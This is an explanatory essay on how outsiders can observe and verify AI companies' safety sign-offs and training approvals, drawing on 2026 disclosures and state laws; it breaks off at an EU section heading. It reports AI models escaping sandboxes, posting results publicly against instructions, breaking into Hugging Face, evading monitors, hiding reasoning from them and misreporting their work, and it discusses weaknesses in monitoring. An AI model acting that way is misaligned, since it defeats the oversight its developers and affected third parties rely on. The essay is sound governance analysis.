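# Verifying and Observing AI Safety Sign-offs and Training Approvals

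## What is a safety sign-off, and what would it mean to verify one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. The company that builds one has to decide whether to start training, whether to continue, whether its own staff may use the result, and whether to release it. A safety sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that the model, or a stage of its development, is safe enough to proceed. A training approval is a sign-off that allows a training run to start, continue, resume or grow.

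Nearly all of this happens inside the company. What an outsider might be able to check depends on when the company makes these decisions during a model's development.

### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development in stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples, largely from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of those examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task.

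Post-training prepares the base model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones, based on human ratings or automatic checks, for example of code. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then add filters, tools and an interface, and deploy the system internally for their own staff or externally for customers. They later update it, often without a new round of pre-training. In practice, the stages overlap a good deal.

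A go or no-go decision can come between any of these stages, or partway through one, when the team tests a saved copy of the unfinished model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, disclosed a hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. Before pre-training there is no model to test, so whoever makes the earliest decision relies on forecasts and results from the previous model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, noted that extrapolating from a run's size did not yet reliably predict what the finished model could do. However, waiting for better evidence puts more money at risk, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a late refusal writes off more of that than an early one.

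### Frameworks, safety cases and the decision itself

Two kinds of document usually surround a sign-off, and it is easy to confuse them with it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy for all its frontier models. It sets out which risks the company measures and what must be in place before it proceeds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR compared twelve frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, so most of these companies had at least said in writing that they might have to stop training too.

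A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a single system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The sketch allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tooling and a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case. A case that shows the company followed its own framework must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Whether anyone can yet make such an argument soundly is a separate question.

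The sign-off is the decision someone makes with these documents available. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker then says yes or no. A sign-off and a safety case can each exist without the other. A manager can approve a training run in a two-line email with no safety case, and a developer can write a thorough safety case and then start training without anyone having read it.

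Training approvals probably have less documentation behind them than releases do. Engineers in the nuclear industry and elsewhere begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until decommissioning. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for frontier AI are mostly made at the point of deployment and argue for safety because tests of the finished system found nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one of many steps. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run, but their main example is also deployment.

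### Five things an outsider might check

"Was there a proper sign-off?" bundles together several questions that have different answers and need different evidence:

1. **Timing:** did somebody make the decision before the work began?
2. **People:** who made it, and who dissented?
3. **Criteria:** which rules or thresholds did they apply?
4. **Evidence:** which test results and arguments did they use?
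5. **Match:** was the run that took place the one they approved?

An invented case helps distinguish these. A company called Tarn plans a pre-training run called Heron, which will use 100,000 chips for 90 days and perform about 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Tarn's published framework rules out any larger run while its current best model, with its refusals switched off, can complete more than 20% of a set of dangerous biology tasks. The chief executive makes the decision, advised by a five-member safety committee. The approval is dated 27 February and covers 90 days of training on a dataset from which Tarn has removed research on making pathogens more dangerous. The chips start on 2 March.

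Suppose Tarn gave an outside lawyer a copy of the approval on 27 February. The lawyer's copy establishes that the approval was written no later than that day. The approval includes the phrase "reviewed by the safety committee", but two of the five members had objected, and the chief executive left their objections out. An outsider who checked only the date would be misled about who supported the decision.

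With the objections put back in, along with the three-to-two vote and every name, Tarn's approval correctly reports who made the decision. But the committee used an internal draft of the framework that set the limit at 40%, and the current model had scored 31%. The public has never seen that draft, and the approval mentions only "our framework".

In the next case, the committee applies the published limit of 20%. The testers report a score of 12%, so Heron passes. That score came from the version that customers use, which refuses most of the dangerous questions. A second test with the refusals switched off gave the 31%, but nobody told the committee. This risk is well known, and seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

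Finally, suppose the testing is fair, the true score is 12%, and the approval is fully in order. In the sixth week, progress is disappointing, so an engineer puts the pathogen research back into the dataset, and the team lets the run go on for 130 days. Everything in the file is accurate, but the team carried out a different run from the one it describes.

The last step, checking whether the training run matched its approval, requires a different kind of proof. An outsider can investigate the timing, people, criteria and evidence through dated copies, minutes and interviews, but whether the run matched its approval is a fact about chips, code and data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a company can falsify its own account of its training data. The paper proposes that the trainer give a third party a "training transcript"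 to test, consisting of the data, the code and saved intermediate copies of the model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of breaking a rule. Tarn could falsely declare that Heron kept to its terms. It could describe the longer run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it lacked approval. Or it could carry out a second run and declare nothing, in which case all five checks on Heron might still pass. No inspection of Heron's file would reveal the second run, so somebody has to account for the chips to catch it.

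### Observable, verifiable, witnessed

A sign-off is observable if outsiders can see that the decision took place, who made it, when and on what terms. If Tarn had posted all this on its website on 27 February, Heron's approval would have been observable, but the public would still have had to take Tarn's word for it. A claim about the decision is verifiable if outsiders can check it without relying on the word of the party making the claim. A witness is an outsider who is present at the sign-off, or receives a record of it at the time, and can later confirm what happened.

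Any of these can exist without the others. If a government inspector watches the committee vote and keeps quiet about it, Tarn has a witness but the public has seen nothing. Tarn could instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the content of the approval without revealing it. If Tarn released the document two years later, anyone could check that it was the same text, even if no witness had been involved. An inspector can vouch only for what they saw, which here includes the vote in February but not the dataset in April.

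*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) examined how far developers can make claims about their systems that other parties can assess. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification more loosely, as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Its list of things to verify includes the properties of a training run and whether the developer applied specified safety tests. The brief also acknowledges that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for the people who build them. A sign-off is easier to verify in that respect because it is something people did on a particular day, and confirming that they did it doesn't require understanding the inside of a neural network.

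How strict a check must be depends on whom it has to catch. Shavit assumes a developer who may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. A notice on such a developer's website provides very little assurance. Verification also can't provide certainty, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence that a claim is true.

### Who might be looking

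The public is poorly placed to verify a sign-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that openness alone cannot produce well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors examine non-public material and publish their conclusions. Their audits would cover internal deployment and the company's safety decision-making as well as released products, and they would have access to governance records and staff. An auditor with that access could have found Heron's missing objections and the unreported test. The public would then be trusting the auditor instead of Tarn, which is an improvement only if the auditor is independent and competent.

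A regulator, unlike an auditor, can require Tarn to keep records and punish it if they turn out to be false. A rival company would like to know that Tarn is holding back under the same rules, so that its own caution doesn't just give Tarn the lead. The rival is also the observer Tarn least wants to show anything to.

Another state is in the same position as the rival but has more at stake. It may disregard documents from Tarn and assurances from Tarn's government, so minutes and signatures would be of little use to it. It would mainly care whether the run matched its description and whether there were other, undeclared runs. Shavit wants checks of this kind to hold up even against government hackers.

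### Why training approvals are harder to see than releases

Customers, journalists and researchers notice when a model is released, and anyone who knows that the company promised a sign-off can ask to see it. The start of a training run is much harder to notice, because the chips sit in a data centre that may be busy day and night anyway. Shavit observes that even when an outsider knows the facility, there is no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse, because the hardware is the same and the runs differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and in what configuration.

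A release also has a date, but the start of training is less clear because the stages overlap and a run can stop, resume or grow. People have to agree on what counts as training before anyone can establish that an approval came first.

Internal use then delays when outsiders can see anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced systems appeared to be absent. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), external release brings at least some accountability because companies often fix problems once the public can see them, while internal use creates no such pressure. A model that helps with a company's research also shapes the models the company will sell later.

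Companies also have a commercial reason not to announce an approval, since doing so reveals the training run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new pre-training run among the sensitive facts that competitors could use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one way to disclose runs without making them public. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firms that supply the computing power would check the notice before granting access.

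Such a notice would cover only runs that go ahead. A decision against training leaves even less evidence for outsiders to find. If Tarn's chief executive had sided with the two objectors in February, the chips would have gone to other work, and nobody outside Tarn would have known a decision had been made unless the company mentioned it.

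## What can outsiders see of the approvals AI companies give now?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that gives some account of who approves a dangerous model. Outsiders can therefore learn the procedure before the company uses it. They have a harder time finding out how the company applied it to a particular model, and they tend to learn of a training approval after training has started.

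### Who signs at each company

At OpenAI, approval starts with the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads a Capabilities Report, on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the protections work. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

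Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, led a panel of four that could halt any release it found unsafe. Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined later. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, but it is less clear whether that includes a veto over the start of a training run.

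OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. So only a Critical model triggers anything like a training approval, and until late summer 2026 OpenAI had never rated a model Critical.

Of the five things an outsider might check, OpenAI publishes most about criteria and evidence. Its capability thresholds have been public since April 2025. With each major release it also publishes a system card, a long report of test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on internal deployment, safeguards and the evaluations behind each capability rating. The card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's main release of September 2026, includes a dated log of later edits (OpenAI, 2026). But a system card comes out with the model, after the decision has been made.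 Outsiders know which offices take part but not how anyone voted, and they cannot check whether a training run matched its approval.

Published criteria let outsiders catch some apparent breaches. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the release of GPT-5.3 Codex with OpenAI's framework. According to Fortune (2026), the group found that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. The group needed no access to the company to make the comparison, but it could not settle the dispute because OpenAI was the only authority on what its rule meant.

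The criteria can also change. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, so outsiders should at least hear about it.

Anthropic's executives give the approvals under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company publishes risk reports that explain why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. The May 2025 version of the policy also sent high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. In an exchange reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He added that a separate framework,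 which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei may be right that a rigid rule would sometimes force a bad decision. But outsiders can check a company's actions against a fixed commitment to stop much more easily than against a promise to use good judgement. Amodei instead pointed to what the company had given up. Anthropic first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 and did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the June date, but they depend on Anthropic for the February date and the reason for the delay.

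Anthropic made a more unusual disclosure on 10 November 2026 in its amended S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. It said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies when AI speeds up the company's research by enough, whether that speed-up has been observed or is only expected. Anthropic said it was relying on expectations about future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The conclusion, its approximate date and the rule behind it are therefore public, but the evidence is a forecast that nobody outside the company can rerun. The statement deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over a misleading filing. It also goes somewhat against Anthropic's commercial interest, since it tells investors that stricter precautions may apply.

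Google DeepMind's framework is the vaguest of the three about who decides. In the 2025 edition, when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate" governance bodies review and approve a response plan. The framework lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust and Compliance Council as examples, joined by "and/or". An outsider knows roughly what sort of body will approve the plan, but cannot tell afterwards which one did.

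All these frameworks scored badly in the most detailed comparison so far. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company that adopted every good practice found in the twelve frameworks would score 52%. Hardly any company had specified the level of capability at which it would pause development. Without such a level, outsiders have no public threshold against which to check a training approval. The study graded documents, however, and a company may act better or worse than its document.

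### OpenAI's decisions from July to October 2026

OpenAI disclosed an unusually large number of decisions to pause and restart work in 2026, so its disclosures are the best available evidence of how much outsiders learn in practice.

| Decision | When OpenAI made it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore staff access to a long-running model | Several weeks before 20 July | 20 July |
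| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the July security incident | 18 August |
| Treat Astra as possibly Critical | Night of 6 August | 7 August |
| Restart a large training run | 28 August | 1 September |
| Pause training a second time | About 20 September | 25 September |
| Drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | 28 September |
| Resume training | 1 October | 23 October |

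Each time OpenAI let work go ahead, the work had already started again before the public heard about it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model kept finding ways around the limits of its sandbox, the closed-off environment where it ran. Once, when instructed to post its results only to an internal channel, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, built a system to monitor whole sessions, and then restored access for a limited group of staff.

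OpenAI's evidence for restoring access came from rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It gave no count, no pass mark and no name for whoever made that judgement, but it did describe some of the misses. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to kill, and only a time-out prevented it. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. Readers might well dispute that these events were low severity, and they can do so only because OpenAI published the examples.

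Outsiders could confirm part of this story because the misbehaviour had left a public trace in the GitHub post, which other participants in the same programming contest had already built on and cited. The decision to restore access had left no trace outside the company.

The next day OpenAI disclosed a worse incident, in which its models got onto the internet during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward the following Tuesday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to the police. The public therefore had an account of the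 incident that did not depend on OpenAI's word.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. Approving a test is of little use if nobody notices when the test goes outside its limits.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment protections off to measure what the models could do in an attack. The safeguards it had described with some confidence on 20 July therefore did not apply to these tests, and an outsider would most like to see the sign-off that allowed the tests to run without them. In July OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee, but the briefings concerned controls it adopted after the incident. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail. An OpenAI spokesperson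 told Fortune (2026) that the company would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers, but gave no date. The longer account followed on 26 August.

The quickest disclosure in the series came between those two dates. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Roughly, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. This definition was already public, so outsiders knew what the finding meant, but they could not check it because OpenAI cited internal evaluations and expert assessments without giving results. OpenAI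 promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. It also paused Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but did not say which activities these were.

In its August post on pacing, OpenAI disclosed the hold on its largest planned run and said it had already stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also acknowledged that before July its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Now a monitor would examine all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If the monitor raised a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI put the computation needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. These claims are specific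 enough for an inspector to test on site, but nobody could confirm from outside even that the two-week pause happened.

### How the held run resumed, and whether the condition was circular

The hold was brief. OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had restarted "the large frontier RL [reinforcement learning] run that was previously paused" on 28 August. This is probably the run it had described ten days earlier as its largest planned one, although readers have to infer that from the wording.

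Outsiders can see almost nothing of the approval itself. The public learned the date of the restart four days afterward, but not the date of the decision. OpenAI did not say who approved the restart, whether the Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation or whether anyone objected. It justified the restart by saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. The same post confirmed that Astra was Critical, which made the restart one of the first decisions for which the framework's rule about safeguards during development mattered.

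When a model is Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but in 2025 it had not written down what that standard was. The company would therefore write the standard, judge its own safeguards against it and end the halt, and outsiders would have no standard set in advance for judging whether it had restarted too early. Oversight by the board committee would not help much, because even if the committee did its job flawlessly, the public wouldn't know what it had required. Other companies' frameworks have the same gap. They describe in some detail the capabilities that should trigger action, but then allow work to proceed once the risk is "acceptable" or some equivalent. The main exception is security against theft, where several companies refer to a scale of levels developed by the research organisation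 RAND.

The condition is not literally circular. On 18 August, before the restart, OpenAI published much of what it now required: stronger isolation for code that models write, barriers between risky workloads and the internet, continuous attack testing, and monitoring with a time limit for the response. A company could fail those requirements, and some of OpenAI's own workloads did, since it kept them paused until they complied.

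OpenAI's July post on long-running models also contains the beginnings of a more general reply. The company argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a new model will do, and that it had learned what to test for by watching the model in use. If so, a standard written in 2025 would have missed the failures that mattered in 2026. This is a good reason to revise a standard often, but it doesn't explain why the company could not announce, before each restart, which results would allow the run to proceed.

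A narrower version of the objection therefore still holds. OpenAI published a list of controls before it restarted the run, but it never stated publicly what result would have kept the run on hold. In August it said it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", without saying how much more.

The test results that OpenAI published on 1 September mostly support its decision to release Astra, rather than its decision to go ahead with the training runs it had held back. In tests designed to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The runs that OpenAI had held back longest were for future versions of Astra. Reinforcement learning can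 change a model's behaviour, so good scores for the current version are only indirect evidence about the next one.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could also sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI noted that these results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade detection, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. Still, monitoring was one of the main safeguards for the run OpenAI had restarted six days earlier, so an outsider assessing that restart would have wanted to see these results beforehand.

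### A second pause and a model that never shipped

On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had designed to have no internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and disclosed the incident on 25 September.

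These numbers allow a small check that the July events did not. In August, OpenAI set a limit of 30 minutes for resolving the most serious alerts. Two and a half hours is well over that, though OpenAI may not have broken its limit if this alert had a lower priority or staff at first took it for a false alarm. An outsider can raise the question because OpenAI committed to a figure before the incident and reported another after it.

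OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its decision not to do so became public on 28 September, and Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model had also become less "lazy" on hard tasks, and the company faced a trade-off between persistence and restraint.

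This was an unusually full disclosure for a refusal, with reasons and a named official to explain them, but it is nearly impossible to check. Outsiders can test a model once OpenAI releases it. Mint notes that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which seems at odds with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model. Nobody outside the company could run such a comparison on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI did not release it. The refusal also covered only the release. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, which would need separate approvals.

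### The September guidelines for training

On 29 September, while its best models were still on hold, OpenAI published guidelines for approving reinforcement learning runs. These guidelines are the closest thing in its record to a formal training approval.

Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, the team would write a safety case before a training run, covering the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, reports that several senior managers would review the case and that each could veto the run. The suggested reviewers are the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

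The guidelines also call for written dissents, called "pre-mortems", that imagine how the run might go wrong, and for public disclosure afterwards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a further recommendation to store transcripts of what agents do where nobody can later overwrite them. If OpenAI did all this, a later investigator could find out who approved a run, who had doubts, what evidence they had and what the model went on to do. The blogger thezvi welcomed the plan as far better than existing practice but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power would not be limited to a single level of management. This seems right, because three executives who share the same deadlines may not act as independent checks.

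The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says AI models are too unpredictable for it to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power yet. An outsider therefore cannot assume that any particular run has had a safety case.

The first opportunity to find out came when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, two days after it published the guidelines. It announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI justified the decision by citing security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems. Teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the research environment and found unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those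 flaws and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

The public did not learn who had approved the resumption or whether anyone had used a veto. The one piece of outside evidence it got was from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during that review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

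### Stage reviews and shared thresholds

By November OpenAI was describing its approvals as a regular procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on the 18th, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies mostly on containment and monitoring during research, because that is when it is least sure of the model's alignment. As a model gains wider access, the company has to rely more on the model's alignment.

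This helps outsiders see where the sign-offs should be, including at the step from research to internal use. It is less definite about who signs. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework had the group review the safeguards and make recommendations. The word "may" could simply reflect how many minor decisions a company makes in research, but it also means that an outsider who hears that a model has passed its stage review cannot conclude that the group looked at it. A review between stages also might not cover a decision made within a stage, such as whether to restart a training run after a pause.

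OpenAI's latest proposal would make some of the criteria public in advance. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for thresholds shared by all leading developers. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it built a model beyond the next threshold. The first threshold would concern whether the developer could still monitor its models reliably. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind.

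Anthropic has said that it delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and that the decision was independent of any security incident, but OpenAI can no more confirm the delay or the reason for it than the public can. Shared thresholds would help only if companies could check one another's measurements. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and it has published a history of its own models' scores. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposal, the scores come from the company's internal code, and third parties cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step.

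## What must companies record, file or publish by law?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 requires a company to get approval before it trains a frontier model. Companies must describe how they manage risk, publish part of that description, send other parts to a government office and avoid false statements about it. Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model or when something goes wrong. Only the EU requires companies to give notice of a model that may still be in training.

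The US federal government briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, but companies did not have to wait for a reply. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure. The heavier duties apply to large developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

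Starting a training run can therefore bring a company under the law, but it doesn't require the company to file anything. Suppose Tarn, the invented company with the training run called Heron, earns enough to count as large. When Heron starts on 2 March, Tarn doesn't have to tell any state office.

Tarn must publish a safety framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, which is close to a sign-off. The list does not include the decision to train, so a framework can satisfy the law without including a training approval.

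If a large developer does put a rule about training in its framework, however, it must follow that rule or risk a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Tarn broke the law when its committee let Heron start under an unpublished limit of 40% instead of the published 20%. The drawback is that companies now have a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

Tarn could also have changed the rule. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If Tarn had formally adopted the 40% limit on 27 February, the public might not have seen it until 29 March, nearly four weeks into the run.

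The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time a company releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Release means making the model available to a third party for use, so a model that only the company's own staff use does not need a report.

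SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An official could learn from them about a dangerous model long before its release, but the company writes them, and they cover the use of a model rather than the decision to train it.

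Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what counts as a critical safety incident. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall outside all three. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests meant to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic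 risk. These conditions give a company considerable room to argue that it had nothing to report.

The ban on false statements may be the most useful part of SB 53 for checking a sign-off. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about whether they followed their frameworks. Suppose Tarn publicly cites the score of 12% but omits the second test, which was run with refusals switched off. California's attorney general, the only official who can sue, might have a good case but would first need to discover the omission. SB 53 protects safety staff who report such omissions. Tarn could still argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the law, and point out that its committee never saw the second result.

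SB 53 doesn't require Tarn to record who approved Heron, how they voted or who objected. It also doesn't designate an executive to sign the framework, the transparency report or the confidential summaries.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is very similar but was not yet fully in force in early December. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

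The recipient is DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with it by 1 January. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that they must also renew their statement at least every two years or when ownership changes. Developers must send DIGIT summaries of their internal catastrophic-risk assessments as well. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the department has set quarterly deadlines for these summaries, so developers will have less freedom over timing than in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

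The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will review companies' frameworks with DIGIT and evaluate AI systems independently. Companies do not need the centre's consent to train a model, and reviewing a framework would not by itself show whether a company had followed it on a particular training run.

Illinois comes closer to checking that. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to The Paypers, combines similar duties with independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor could compare Tarn's published limit of 20% with the limit its committee used. How much the public learned would depend on what the auditor could examine and what had to be published.

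### The European Union's notice and model report

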